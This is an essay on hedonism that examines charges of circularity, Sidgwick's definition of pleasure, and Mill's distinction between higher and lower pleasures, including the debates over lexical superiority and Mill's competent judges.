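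This argument is not circular, but it works only for someone who already has another standard, because nobody could know the two percentages without first sorting some pleasures into good and bad on other grounds. A quantitative hedonist doesn't count any pleasures as bad, but might use later pleasures as evidence of how *much* somebody enjoys something. A woman who has gone to the opera every month for forty years presumably enjoys it a good deal, but a bully who keeps bullying gives us the same kind of evidence.

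### Pleasure defined as valuable experience

An argument for hedonism can also be circular because of how it defines "pleasure". Some hedonists define pleasure as intrinsically valuable experience, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this allows an argument that is "close to perfectly circular". On this definition, to say that all pleasures are intrinsically valuable is to say that all intrinsically valuable experiences are intrinsically valuable. That is undeniable, but it doesn't answer the critic of base pleasures. The critic will ask whether the drunkard's delight in breaking crockery is a pleasure in this sense, which is the same as asking whether it is intrinsically valuable.

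The definition still leaves hedonists with one substantive claim, as the encyclopedia points out. The thesis that *only* pleasures have final value for a person now means that only experiences do. That could be false, for instance if having loyal friends is good for people apart from its effect on their experience.

The definition is also hard to apply, because it does not help you tell whether an experience is valuable for its own sake or only for what it leads to. You could ask whether you would like the experience to continue for its own sake, but then the theory comes close to saying that what is good for people is getting what they want, which is a rival to hedonism. You could instead describe how such experiences feel, but that returns to the felt-quality account.

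Sidgwick defines pleasure as a feeling that is "at least implicitly apprehended as desirable" by the intelligent being who has it. He uses the word "desirable" because the only quality he can find that all pleasures share is their relation to desire and the will. He rejects the simpler proposal, which he finds in Herbert Spencer and Alexander Bain, that a pleasure is a feeling we are moved to seek or keep. He says the strength of a motive is a poor measure of pleasure or pain, since being tickled makes us want very much to get away but is hardly painful. In the next chapter, he adds that the person must find the feeling desirable "considered merely as feeling", leaving aside its conditions and consequences. So on his definition, whether a feeling is a pleasure does not depend on what it leads to.

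Two of Sidgwick's contemporaries, T. H. Green and F. H. Bradley, accused him of making hedonism a tautology. Shaver (2016) explains the charge in *Sidgwick on Pleasure*. Sidgwick takes pleasure to be desirable consciousness, and by both "desirable" and "good" he means what ought to be desired. So "pleasure is good" means "what ought to be desired ought to be desired".

Sidgwick partly concedes this, admitting that on his definition the basic claim of hedonism has "chiefly a negative significance", because it means only that nothing except desirable feeling is ultimately desirable. This is still a substantial claim, much like the one a hedonist can still make after defining pleasure as valuable experience.

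Shaver thinks Sidgwick conceded too much by moving from feelings that *appear* desirable to feelings that *are* desirable. If pleasures are feelings that appear desirable to the person who has them, then "pleasures are desirable" is not a tautology, because a feeling can appear desirable without being so. Sidgwick makes this point himself when he discusses the Stoics, who recognised that pleasure exists but did not think it at all desirable. He says a Stoic can accept the definition and add that philosophy shows the appearance to be an illusion.

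On this reading, the definition is fair to both sides. A bully's enjoyment appears desirable to the bully as a feeling, so it is a pleasure, and a critic can grant this and still call it worthless. But the hedonist now needs an argument that the appearance is correct.

Shaver suggests an argument on Sidgwick's behalf, though he calls it very speculative. If something appears to be true, that is some reason to believe it, unless there is a reason to distrust the appearance. If a new computer appears desirable to me, I may be wrong, because what matters is what I could do with it. But if a feeling appears desirable merely as a feeling, while I am having it, it is harder to see what I could be wrong about. So unless someone can explain the appearance away, I should conclude that the feeling is desirable.

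If this argument works, it works for cruel pleasures too, because the bully is judging only the feeling, which doesn't include the victim's suffering. A critic might say that evolution gave us a taste for a rival's humiliation whether or not that pleasure was good for us. But evolution explains our taste for food in much the same way, so the critic would need to say why the explanation discredits the pleasure of cruelty but not that of eating.

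Shaver considers the obvious objection that thinking a feeling desirable cannot make it desirable. He replies that the thought and the absence of any explanation that discredits it together make the feeling desirable. This is hard to believe. If nobody can discredit a witness, we have a reason to trust the witness, but that doesn't make the testimony true. The argument is more convincing as a reason for believing that pleasures are good than as an account of why they are.

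A hedonist could define pleasure as simply a sensation, without mentioning value. They would then not be stipulating that pleasure is good, but they would have to show that it is. Sobel, in *Varieties of Hedonism* (2002), repeats Peter Railton's joke that something might be good for a person to the extent that it is full of cholesterol. This theory isn't circular, but cholesterol has nothing to do with what we mean by a person's well-being.

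Moore argued that no definition of this sort is correct. Whatever natural property a philosopher proposes, we can still sensibly ask whether things with that property are good, so the property can't be what "good" means. Sobel replies that this proves little, since somebody can know that an object is a cube without realising that it has twelve edges. Moore's question is still useful for checking whether a definition is merely stipulated. Whether pleasure is good, in the ordinary sense of "pleasure", is a real question, so a hedonist whose definition makes it a silly one has changed what the question means.

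### Do hedonists beg the question?

*Hedonistic Theories*, a set of teaching notes from Lander University, argues that hedonists beg the question, or assume what they are supposed to be proving, when they reply to three counterexamples from the philosopher John Hospers. In one, two people get equal pleasure, one from throwing dishes and the other from playing the piano. Another is the happiness of an insane man, to which the notes add the case of a drug addict. The third is a murderer who gets a big thrill out of killing people. Hedonists always reply that the pleasure is intrinsically good and that any difference or defect lies in what it leads to. The notes call this reply viciously circular because it rules out all possible counterexamples.

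A theory can rule out all counterexamples without being at fault, since every necessary truth does so. Geometry, for instance, rules out four-sided triangles. But it is unfair to dismiss a counterexample only because it conflicts with the theory. A hedonist begs the question by arguing that the murderer's thrill must be good because all pleasures are good. A critic who replies only that the thrill is surely worthless merely asserts what the hedonist denies.

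The hedonist in the notes gives one independent argument, that the addict must be better off on drugs or he would not be inclined to take them. This isn't circular, but it is weak because, as Sidgwick saw, the strength of an urge is a poor guide to pleasure. An addict may crave a drug he has nearly stopped enjoying.

Appealing to consequences is a better strategy, as long as the hedonist uses it to explain why people would think a pleasure worthless even if it were good. Sidgwick offers this kind of explanation for cases in which people seem to value knowledge, beauty or virtue above pleasure. He thinks they really prefer the effects they expect the state of mind to have on later ones, or something outside their present consciousness, rather than the state of mind itself.

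We can test such an explanation. If people look down on a cruel pleasure because of its usual consequences, they should think better of it once they are sure it has none. This is why Moore insisted, against Sidgwick, on looking at each state apart from its consequences. He thought it "undoubtedly false" that people commend each state in proportion to how pleasant it is.

The hedonist can reply that habits of judgment are hard to shake, so we may still disapprove of a cruel joke even after agreeing that nobody will ever find out who played it. Or the hedonist can say that we are really judging the joker's character. Sobel considers a similar reply about a person wired to electrodes that produce as much pleasure as possible. Hedonists suspect that people who think poorly of this life are judging it morally. Sobel answers that even people practiced in separating moral value from a person's own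 good still think there are better lives to lead.

That is a sensible way to test the hedonist's explanation, because these people are the least likely to confuse the two. Malicious pleasures are a harder case, since philosophers who know the distinction well still disagree about whether such pleasures are good for the people who have them. A hedonist is not begging the question if they would give up the explanation on finding that careful judges all agreed the joker's pleasure was worthless *to the joker*. If they would still blame habit or moral feeling, the charge is fair, because they have made the theory immune to evidence.

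## Mill's distinction between higher and lower pleasures

Bentham could explain why the drunkard's pleasure usually does more harm than the playgoer's, but he could not say that it was worth less in itself, because the two were equal in amount. John Stuart Mill (1806–1873), who grew up on Bentham's philosophy, thought a hedonist could say that it was worth less. He argues in *Utilitarianism* that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount.

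### The argument of chapter 2

Mill starts from the complaint that hedonism is "a doctrine worthy only of swine". Crisp (1997), in *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism*, thinks Mill was almost certainly answering Thomas Carlyle, who had called utilitarianism a "pig philosophy". Mill first gives the Epicureans' reply that the critics are the ones who insult humanity, since they assume that people can enjoy only what pigs enjoy. Human beings have higher faculties and, once aware of them, do not count anything as happiness that leaves them out.

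Mill says that earlier utilitarians preferred mental pleasures to bodily ones mainly because mental pleasures last longer, are safer and cost less. He thinks they proved their case but could also have taken "higher ground" by saying that some kinds of pleasure are more valuable by their nature. He says it would be absurd to judge pleasures by quantity alone when we consider both quality and quantity in judging everything else.

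Mill judges the quality of pleasures by the preferences of people who have experienced them. If all or almost all the people who have experienced two pleasures decidedly prefer one, "irrespective of any feeling of moral obligation to prefer it", that one is the more desirable. If people who know both well prefer one even though it brings more discontent, and would not give it up for "any quantity of the other pleasure which their nature is capable of", Mill says we can conclude that it is so superior in quality that quantity hardly matters.

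Mill calls it an unquestionable fact that people who can enjoy both kinds of pleasure prefer a way of life that uses their higher faculties. In his view, few people would agree to become an animal in return for all the pleasures an animal can have. No intelligent person would agree to be a fool, and no person of feeling and conscience would agree to be selfish and base, even if they believed that the fool and the rascal were more satisfied. The only exceptions Mill allows are people so unhappy that they would swap their lives for almost any other.

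Mill considers several explanations of this reluctance, including pride and the love of liberty, and decides that the best name for it is a "sense of dignity". In people who have it strongly, this sense is so large a part of happiness that they can want anything that conflicts with it only momentarily. So they are not sacrificing happiness when they refuse to become fools. Mill thinks that anyone who believes they are has confused happiness with contentment, which comes easily to a creature that cannot enjoy much. He concludes that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and he discounts the opinion of a fool who disagrees because, unlike Socrates, the fool knows only one side of the question.

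The appeal to dignity makes the test harder to interpret. Someone who shudders at the thought of becoming a pig may be imagining a shame that pigs don't feel. This reaction is good evidence that the person would hate to *become* a pig, but weaker evidence about how good a pig's pleasures are.

Mill then considers people who choose lower pleasures over higher ones. Some give in to temptation while knowing that the higher pleasure is better. He says this is no evidence against his view, because people also ruin their health for bodily pleasures while knowing that health is the greater good. Others have noble enthusiasms when young but become lazy and selfish as they age. Mill believes they lost the capacity for higher pleasures before they devoted themselves to lower ones. He compares that capacity to a tender plant and says it soon dies in most young people if their work and company do not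 exercise it. If so, their choices do not count against his view either, but critics have asked whether he picks his judges to suit his conclusion.

Mill never says that lower pleasures are worthless. In his view, the best life is as rich as possible in enjoyments, in both quantity and quality, so the drunkard's delight in breaking crockery is still good for the drunkard. Mill can answer the weak objection, that this delight is worth less than the playgoer's, but he does no more than Bentham to answer the strong objection, that it is worth nothing.

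### How much better is a higher pleasure?

Readers disagree about how far Mill thought quality outweighs quantity. Beaumont (2021) compares several readings in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*. On the lexical reading, which Jonathan Riley defends, one pleasure is higher in quality than another only if the smallest amount of it is more valuable than any finite amount of the other. The best evidence for this reading is an 1854 diary entry in which Mill writes that "less of a higher kind is preferable to more of a lower" and sets no limit on how much more.

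Another argument, made by Beaumont, relies on the wording of *Utilitarianism*, where Mill says there is "but one possible answer" to what he means by a difference in quality. If only one condition is enough to make a pleasure higher, then every higher pleasure must meet it. Beaumont thinks the condition is that people would not trade the pleasure for any quantity of another, and that the sentence about a simple preference is a rough first version of it. Mill himself had complained that Bentham could not bear to say slightly more than the truth in one sentence and correct it in the next.

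But Mill's full phrase is any quantity "which their nature is capable of", and nobody is capable of a million years of pleasure. This suggests a weaker reading, on which a higher pleasure only has to be better than as much of the lower one as a person could experience in a lifetime. In Beaumont's example, the weaker reading implies that a human life with the bare minimum of mental pleasure is better than a pig's life full of bodily pleasure, while the lexical reading implies that it is better than any number of such pigs' lives put together.

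A third reading applies the ranking to whole ways of life. Mill's main examples compare being a human with being a pig and being educated with being an ignoramus, and he writes of "modes of existence". Beaumont suggests that a person can take pleasure in a whole way of life, in addition to the separate pleasures in it, and that Mill is ranking this pleasure. The pleasures of reading and eating dessert might then differ only in quantity when the same person does both.

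### Chocolate, sex, reading and opera

Two recent critics have used everyday preferences against Mill. Michael Hauskeller argues that most people would not give up sex for any amount of opera, and Kristin Schaupp makes a similar point about chocolate and books. If Mill's judges are ordinary people who enjoy all of these, their preferences seem to contradict his ranking.

Saunders, in *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, replies that Mill never said we should always choose the higher pleasure. Mill's sentence about "any quantity" begins with "if". He is explaining what to conclude about a pleasure that people would not trade for any amount of another, and does not claim that every higher pleasure is like that. He also mentions a rule for measuring quality against quantity, which would be pointless if quality always outweighed quantity. So a reader who is tiring of poetry can sensibly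 put down the book and eat some chocolate cake, because by then the cake offers much more pleasure, though of a lower quality.

Saunders also thinks the critics' comparisons are unfair. Someone who would not give up chocolate for more books may want some of each. To find out which pleasure is better, we should ask people to choose between some reading and some chocolate, instead of between both together and more reading alone. This is a good point, but it also counts against Mill's own examples. An intelligent person can enjoy both philosophy and food while a fool can enjoy only food, so a refusal to become a fool might show only a taste for variety. Saunders accepts that Mill was careless here.

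Sex is not simply a bodily pleasure either. Saunders contrasts a one-night stand with sex that expresses intimacy in a long relationship, which may well use higher faculties. On this view, a pleasure is high or low only in comparison with another. Crisp agrees, and says he would prefer the taste of a good cappuccino to any amount of scratching an itch, and reading philosophy to any amount of the cappuccino.

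Saunders concludes that Mill's theory can accommodate whatever we decide about reading and chocolate. This protects Mill from counterexamples, but it leaves the theory with no reason of its own to rank *King Lear* above breaking crockery, because the ranking depends on which one competent judges prefer. Saunders also makes slightly too much of the word "if". Mill goes on to say that intelligent people would not give up what they have for the complete satisfaction of every desire they share with the fool. He thus comes close to saying that the condition is met, at least for ways of life.

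### Haydn and the oyster

Crisp uses a story to show why a hedonist might want more than a flexible trade-off. You are a soul in heaven, waiting for a life on Earth, and an angel offers you either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, be cheerful and popular, and die at 77. The oyster will have only mild sensual pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's as long as you like.

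Suppose Haydn gets 100 units of pleasure a year for 77 years, and the oyster gets 0.01 units a year. Haydn's total is 7,700 units. The oyster reaches the same total after 770,000 years.

| Length of the oyster's life | Oyster's total | Haydn's total | Better life, if we add up the pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77 years | 0.77 | 7,700 | Haydn's |
| 100,000 years | 1,000 | 7,700 | Haydn's |
| 770,000 years | 7,700 | 7,700 | Neither |
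| 1,000,000 years | 10,000 | 7,700 | The oyster's |

The oyster never gets bored, because in the story it enjoys its ten-millionth bask as much as its first. Giving Haydn extra credit for quality only delays the point at which the oyster catches up. If each unit of his pleasure counted for 1,000 times as much as a unit of the oyster's, the oyster would need 770 million years, but the angel can grant it a life that long. So Mill needs to claim not only that quality matters, but that some higher pleasures are worth more than *any* amount of some lower ones.

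Lexical superiority has this result because it keeps the two kinds of pleasure in separate totals. We compare the totals of higher pleasure first and use the lower pleasures only to break a tie, as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first is the same. Suppose 6,000 of Haydn's units come from higher pleasures, such as composing, and the other 1,700 from lower ones, such as field sports. We can write his life as (6,000, 1,700), and an oyster's life of *t* years as (0, 0.01*t*). Since 6,000 is more than 0, Haydn's life is better than the oyster's however large *t* is, and even a life of (1, 0) would be better. As Crisp says, Mill can hold that a single pleasure of Haydn's, such as conducting the *Oxford* Symphony at his own degree ceremony, is worth more than any amount of the oyster's.

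On the weaker reading, Mill's principle covers only as much pleasure as a person could experience, so it no longer applies once the angel has made the oyster's life long enough to contain more than that.

Many people would choose Haydn's life, but this supports Mill less than it seems to, because Haydn also achieves great things, and achievement may be good for people apart from the pleasure it brings. His pleasures are also far more *intense* than the oyster's. In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) discuss Derek Parfit's similar choice between a century of ecstasy and an eternity in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes. They point out that a hedonist could prefer the century without believing that pleasures differ in quality, by holding that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as a century of intense pleasure.

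A better test of Mill's view would compare Haydn with a healthy glutton whose pleasures are just as intense and who lives ten times as long. Some people who would immediately reject the oyster's life might hesitate over the glutton's.

### Gin and tonic at six o'clock

Crisp thinks lexical superiority would make life very austere. Suppose that at six o'clock you could either go on reading Hegel or have a gin and tonic. If any amount of the higher pleasure is better than every amount of the lower, you should read for as long as you can properly enjoy it, and have the drink only when you are too tired to read. By the same reasoning, you should stop for dinner only if hunger is spoiling your concentration, however delicious dinner would be.

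Crisp would choose the pleasure of reading all of Jane Austen over any amount of gentle massage. But he thinks it would be rational to give up just *Northanger Abbey* in return for a huge and varied amount of lower pleasure. Suppose each of Austen's six finished novels gives one unit of higher pleasure. The lexical view ranks six units of higher pleasure with no lower pleasure above five units of higher pleasure with a million units of lower pleasure, which is very hard to believe.

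Beaumont answers that Mill was ranking ways of life. Someone who gives up a little reading for a lot more dessert still has a life that includes reading, so they have not moved from a higher way of life to a lower one. Crisp, too, finds Mill's claim plausible once he applies it to whole lives.

This removes the austerity, but it also leaves Mill without an answer to Moore's example. The drunkard and the playgoer are both human beings, and could be the same man on different nights. If only ways of life differ in quality, his 600 units of pleasure from breaking crockery are worth as much to him as his 600 units from *King Lear*. Mill could add that a man who spent every night breaking crockery would eventually lose his taste for Shakespeare, but that is a point about consequences, which Bentham could have made.

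Crisp's judgments about Austen suggest a compromise, in which enough reading is better than any amount of massage, although a single novel is not.

### Small steps from the symphony to the bath

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz define the two relations precisely in *Millian Superiorities* (2005). I will call the first strong superiority, as they do in their later paper.

- One good is *strongly superior* to another if a single unit of it is better than any number of units of the other.
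- One good is *weakly superior* to another if some number of units of it, taken together, are better than any number of units of the other.

They assume that we can compare any two goods or collections of goods, that the ranking is transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C), and that more of a good is always better than less. From this they prove that in any finite sequence of goods whose first member is weakly superior to its last, at least one member is weakly superior to the next.

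A sequence of hours could begin with someone listening to a Haydn symphony with complete attention. In each later hour, the listener pays slightly less attention to the music and is slightly more absorbed in the warmth of a bath, until only the bath remains in the last hour. If enough hours of the symphony are better than any number of hours of the bath, then somewhere in the sequence two neighbouring hours hardly differ, yet enough hours like the earlier one are better than any number like the later one.

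The proof starts with three goods, A, B and C, where 10 units of A are better than any amount of C. If 10 units of A are also better than any amount of B, then A is weakly superior to B. If they are not, some amount of B, say 50 units, is at least as good as 10 units of A. Those 50 units must be better than any amount of C, so B is weakly superior to C. In a longer sequence, we can repeat this step until we find a good that is weakly superior to the next one.

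Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show with an example that strong superiority behaves differently. In it, one unit of A is worth 5, one of B is worth 3 and one of C is worth 2, and each further unit of the same good adds half as much value as the one before.

| | One unit | Two units | Any number of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7.5 | Less than 10 |
| B | 3 | 4.5 | Less than 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | Less than 4 |

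A single unit of A is worth 5, more than any amount of C, so A is strongly superior to C. But A is not strongly superior to B, because three units of B are worth 5.25, and B is not strongly superior to C, because two units of C match one of B. So there is no strong break between A and B or between B and C. Each step is still a weak break, as the theorem requires, because two units of A are worth 7.5, more than any amount of B, and two units of B are worth 4.5, more than any amount of C.

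The example works only because the value of a unit depends on what else is present. Three units of B are better than one of A, but six units of B, worth about 5.9, are not as good as two of A. This violates a condition the paper calls Independence, under which replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse. If Independence holds, a sequence whose first member is strongly superior to its last must contain a strong break between two neighbours.

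Cato (2026), in *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority*, proves that the same condition rules out the compromise about Austen. Suppose that 1,000 massages are at least as good as one novel. We can then replace the six novels one at a time, so 6,000 massages are at least as good as all six. So if the six novels together are better than any number of massages, each novel on its own must be too. Cato concludes that even when the first good in a sequence is only weakly superior to the last, some good in it must be strongly superior to the next.

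A follower of Mill could give up Independence. Riley thinks a hedonist cannot do this, because each unit of pleasure contributes as much value as any other. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that this is true only in the sense that, in a life containing ten equal units of pleasure, each contributes a tenth of the value. It doesn't follow that an eleventh would add as much as the tenth did. Their logic is sound, but the result is awkward for a hedonist, who would have to say that the oyster's ten-millionth bask does it almost no good, even though the oyster enjoys it as much as the first.

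The two philosophers who proved the theorem disagree about what to conclude from it. One possible conclusion is that nothing is superior to anything else in this way, because a series of small losses cannot add up to a radical one. The other is that weak superiority is a smaller difference than it sounds, and can hold between goods that are almost equally valuable. In their later paper, they suggest that the first conclusion may be more plausible for pleasures that differ slightly in intensity, and the second for theories on which things besides pleasure are good for people. If so, this is a problem for Mill, whose view requires some pleasures to be superior to others.

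The other readings have the same problem. Socrates could become a fool by losing a tiny amount of understanding each day, so ways of life also form a sequence of small steps. Saunders compares pleasures to philosophers' publications. A committee might rank Edmund Gettier, known for one brilliant paper, below someone with many papers that are nearly as good, but above someone with any number of papers of average undergraduate standard. If so, then at some point between those two standards, enough papers of one standard must be better than any number of slightly worse ones.

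### Refined cruelty

Even if Mill could solve these problems, his distinction would still not separate cruel pleasures from kind ones. He ranks mental pleasures above bodily ones, and cruelty can be highly intellectual. A novelist who enjoys a harsh review of a rival's book may admire the reviewer's wit, follow the criticisms of the plot, and imagine the rival reading them. This takes more imagination and literary judgment than enjoying a warm bath. A man who spends months forging letters to convince a colleague that her friends despise her needs patience, skill and an excellent understanding of other people. If pleasures are higher when they use higher faculties, his pleasure in the forgery ranks above the pleasure of eating a meal.

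Mill could reply that he counts the pleasures of the moral sentiments among the higher ones, and that no person of feeling and conscience would agree to be selfish and base. But his test excludes preferences that come from a feeling of moral obligation, and he says the judges must compare ways of life apart from their "moral attributes" and consequences. Their verdict therefore does not count if they reject the forger's life because it is wrong.

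Mill's judges might instead report that they have enjoyed both kindness and cruelty, and that kindness is the better pleasure. Perhaps most people who had enjoyed both would agree. But we would learn this from their preferences, not from the distinction between mental and bodily pleasures, since kindness and forgery both exercise the mind. And a judge who ranked kindness above the forgery could still rank the forgery above the chips.

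## Two charges against Mill: inconsistency and circular choice of judges

Sidgwick, Green, Bradley and Moore all thought that a hedonist could not rank pleasures by quality and remain a hedonist. According to *Early Criticisms of Mill’s Qualitative Hedonism* (2000), almost every early critic found Mill's arguments unacceptable, though several recent commentators have taken his side. Another complaint is that Mill seems to choose his competent judges because they agree with him.

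### The dilemma

Suppose one person enjoys reading Plato and another enjoys skimming stones. The two pleasures are equally intense and last equally long, but Mill says the reader's is better. Bradley and Moore object to this claim.

1. If the reader's pleasure is better, either it contains more pleasure or something besides pleasure makes it better.
2. If it contains more pleasure, quality is only quantity under another name, and Mill has added nothing to Bentham.
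3. If something besides pleasure makes it better, pleasure is not the only good, and Mill is no longer a hedonist.
4. Therefore Mill has either added nothing to Bentham or given up hedonism.

Bradley says that the word "higher" "has no meaning at all, unless we go to something outside pleasure". Moore compares pleasure with colour. He argues that if colour were the only thing worth having, we could have no reason to prefer red to blue unless red were more of a colour.

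The philosopher R. G. Collingwood accepted the first alternative. According to Rex Martin's *A Defence of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism* (1972), Collingwood read Mill as saying that higher pleasures are more pleasant than lower ones, and thought this ruled out any hedonistic calculus. Most of Mill's defenders instead deny the third premise.

### What has value and what fixes how much

Fletcher denies it by separating the things that have final value from the things that determine how much they have. His version of qualitative hedonism makes three claims:

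1. All pleasures have final value, and nothing else does.
2. All pains have final disvalue, and nothing else does.
3. The final value of a pleasure depends on its intensity, duration and quality. Other things being equal, a pleasure is better if it is more intense, lasts longer or is of higher quality.

Bradley and Moore write as if Mill had replaced the third claim with the claim that *activities* differ in final value. That would contradict the first claim, since reading is an activity, not a pleasure. But Mill can say that the *pleasure* of reading Plato is better than the pleasure of skimming stones, and that reading Plato without pleasure has no final value.

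Fletcher gives the pleasures of reading Plato and skimming stones each an intensity of 10 and a duration of 20, so the amount of each is 200. A qualitative hedonist might multiply that amount by 3 for reading Plato and by 1 for skimming stones. A pluralist, who thinks that things besides pleasure are good, might instead add 400 for the reading itself and nothing for the stone-skimming.

| | Amount of pleasure | Value for the qualitative hedonist | Value for the pluralist |
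|---|---|---|---|
| Reading Plato with pleasure | 200 | 600 | 600 |
| Skimming stones with pleasure | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Reading Plato without pleasure | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Skimming stones without pleasure | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two theories are easy to confuse because they agree about people who are enjoying themselves, but they disagree about the bored reader. Similarly, an amplifier makes a song louder but produces no music when nobody is singing.

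Bentham needs this distinction too. An hour of pleasure is better than half an hour of the same pleasure, but length is not good in itself, since a long toothache is worse than a short one. Crisp makes this point in the *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism*, and says that being noble could likewise affect the value of a pleasure without being a separate good.

A critic may reply that a longer pleasure is better because it contains more of the one good thing, while a higher-quality pleasure does not contain more of it. This difference is real, but it shows that Mill is inconsistent only if a hedonist must hold that value depends on amount alone. Mill denies that, so both Fletcher and Crisp think the argument begs the question.

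Moore's comparison with colour fails for a similar reason. Saunders borrows an example of someone who prefers a Toyota to a Hyundai and thinks the Toyota is a better car, not *more* car. Saunders also describes a wine lover who always wants more of the same wine but would take 125 ml of a good wine over 250 ml of a worse one.

These examples show that "better" need not mean "more", but they help a hedonist less than they seem to. The wine lover presumably chooses the smaller glass for its flavour, so wine is not the only thing he cares about. A follower of Moore will likewise say that somebody who chooses the smaller but nobler pleasure cares about something besides pleasure.

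### Why Moore thought otherwise

Fletcher (2008), in *Mill, Moore, and Intrinsic Value*, traces the charge of inconsistency to Moore's own view that a thing's intrinsic value depends only on its intrinsic nature. On this view, two things exactly alike in themselves must have the same intrinsic value wherever they occur. If the two pleasures are exactly alike and differ only in the faculties they come from, Moore has to say they are equally good. Any extra value must then belong to something else, such as the use of the reader's mind.

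Mill never says that he accepts this principle. Fletcher finds that when Mill calls something "intrinsically" good, he usually means only that it is good as an end rather than as a means. People seem to value some things for their own sake partly because of their history. In an example Fletcher takes from Shelly Kagan, the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be worth more than an identical pen without being more useful. Followers of Moore reply that the valuable thing is the fact that this pen exists, which includes Lincoln's use of it.

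Mill could also accept Moore's principle and say that quality is part of a pleasure's intrinsic nature. He does say that pleasures are not all of one kind. The two pleasures would then differ intrinsically, so Moore's principle would allow them to differ in value.

Fletcher offers Mill another way out, using Moore's idea of an organic unity, a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. A pleasure worth 5 and the use of a higher faculty, worth 0 by itself, might together make a whole worth 10, while the same pleasure with the use of a lower faculty makes a whole worth only 5. This satisfies Moore but may not help a hedonist, because the thing worth 10 is now a pleasure together with the use of a higher faculty, and Fletcher's first claim was that only pleasures have final value.

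Fletcher shows that a qualitative hedonist can be consistent, which leaves open whether Mill was. *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that it is unclear whether Mill's higher pleasures are feelings or activities. Mill counts music and health among pleasures, and he says that the judges prefer a "manner of existence". If his higher pleasures are activities, then he does hold that some activities are better in themselves than others, and Bradley and Moore are right about him. The encyclopedia entry prefers a reading on which Mill thinks happiness consists in using our higher capacities, which is not hedonism.

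### Why should quality matter?

Consistency is a low standard. Someone could hold that pleasures enjoyed indoors are worth twice as much as equal pleasures enjoyed outdoors. This view fits Fletcher's three claims, with being indoors as the measure of quality, but nobody has any reason to believe it.

Fletcher suspects that this is what really troubled Bradley and Moore, and that they confused it with the charge of inconsistency. He agrees with Feldman that a hedonist cannot justify ranking pleasures by quality merely by pointing out that the ranking gives the verdict we wanted about Plato and stones. Almost everybody can see why a stronger or longer pleasure would be better, but it is much harder to see why the pleasure of reading poetry would be better than an equally large pleasure from playing skittles.

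Giving the right verdicts can lend a theory some support only if it could have given the wrong ones. If we think reading Plato is three times as good as skimming stones, we can set the multiplier at 3, and if we later decide it is only one and a half times as good, we can change the multiplier to 1.5. With a separate multiplier for every pleasure, no comparison between two pleasures could count against the theory. Saunders reports Michael Hauskeller's complaint that "quality" in Mill is only a placeholder for whatever makes some pleasures more valuable. By contrast, when we call a car high in quality, we can explain that it is safer or lasts longer.

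Crisp replies on Mill's behalf that every theory of well-being has to stop explaining somewhere. Bentham cannot say why intensity makes a pleasure better, so Mill need not say why nobility does. This is a fair point, but the evidence for intensity doesn't depend on Bentham's theory, since people who have never heard of him prefer the stronger of two similar pleasures. The only evidence that quality matters, however, may be the verdicts it was meant to explain.

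Crisp himself sees a gap in Mill's account. It doesn't explain why a noble experience is worth nothing when the person does not enjoy it, if being noble can make an enjoyable experience better. Crisp imagines a morose naturalist who catalogues the plants and animals of a little-known part of Africa and neither enjoys nor dislikes the work. Crisp thinks the catalogue makes this man's life better, which a hedonist has to deny.

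How strange the denial is depends on how Mill weighs quality. If quality multiplies the amount of pleasure by 3, a naturalist who gets 1 unit of pleasure from work on the catalogue gets 3 units of value and one who gets no pleasure gets 0, which is a small difference. But if a higher pleasure outweighs any amount of a lower one, the work is worth more than a lifetime of good dinners when the naturalist enjoys it even slightly, and nothing otherwise.

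### Opera, drinking and the competent judge

Mill says that to find out which pleasures are higher, we should ask people who know both kinds. If we could identify these people without first deciding which pleasures are better, their preferences would limit the multipliers. The second charge is that Mill cannot identify them without first deciding this.

Mill's requirements for judges seem reasonable at first. Miller, in *John Stuart Mill on The Good Life*, explains that a competent judge must have enjoyed both pleasures, not merely have been present at both activities. Someone forced to sit through a symphony has learned nothing about the pleasure that music lovers take in it. We can also discount the preference of someone who is too tired to enjoy a book and would rather nap. Pomona College's *Mill’s Hedonism* (2019) explains that the pleasure of reading is not available to them just then,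 so they are not choosing between the two pleasures.

Hales (2007) describes people who would rather have a can of Budweiser than a glass of Three Philosophers, a strong Belgian-style ale, even when they could have either. If they never learned to enjoy the ale, Mill can fairly discount their choice. The case is harder if they did learn to enjoy it and still prefer the Budweiser.

Suppose Ruth sang in an opera chorus for ten years and loved it, and also enjoys drinking with her friends. She now spends her evenings in the pub, even when she has a free ticket to *La traviata*. She thinks drinking is the better pleasure, so she is not giving in to temptation. Mill's remaining answer is that she has lost the capacity to enjoy opera.

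That may be true, and we could try to find out. Mill blames people's work and company for the loss, so his explanation is more plausible if Ruth has spent years on night shifts and never meets anyone who likes music than if she still works at the opera house. We could also test her capacity directly, by checking whether she still notices when a singer phrases an aria badly, or whether she listens to Verdi at home when there is nothing to drink. If she no longer responds to music she used to love, it is fair to discount her judgment, as we would discount that of a wine taster with a heavy cold.

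If Ruth still follows every bar and is still moved by the last act, she is a competent judge who prefers drinking, and Mill has to count her vote. Mill might reply that she cannot really be enjoying the opera, because if she were, she would not choose the pub. But he would then be inferring from her choice that she has lost the capacity to enjoy opera, and using that supposed loss to dismiss her choice. He could dismiss any judge who preferred the lower pleasure in the same way.

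Suppose that of a hundred people who have enjoyed both opera and drinking, 60 prefer opera and 40 prefer drinking. Five of the 60 and 25 of the 40 fail an independent test of whether they can still enjoy both.

| Who counts as a judge | Prefer opera | Prefer drinking | Share preferring opera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who has enjoyed both | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Those who pass the independent test | 55 | 15 | 79% |
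| Those who prefer opera | 60 | 0 | 100% |

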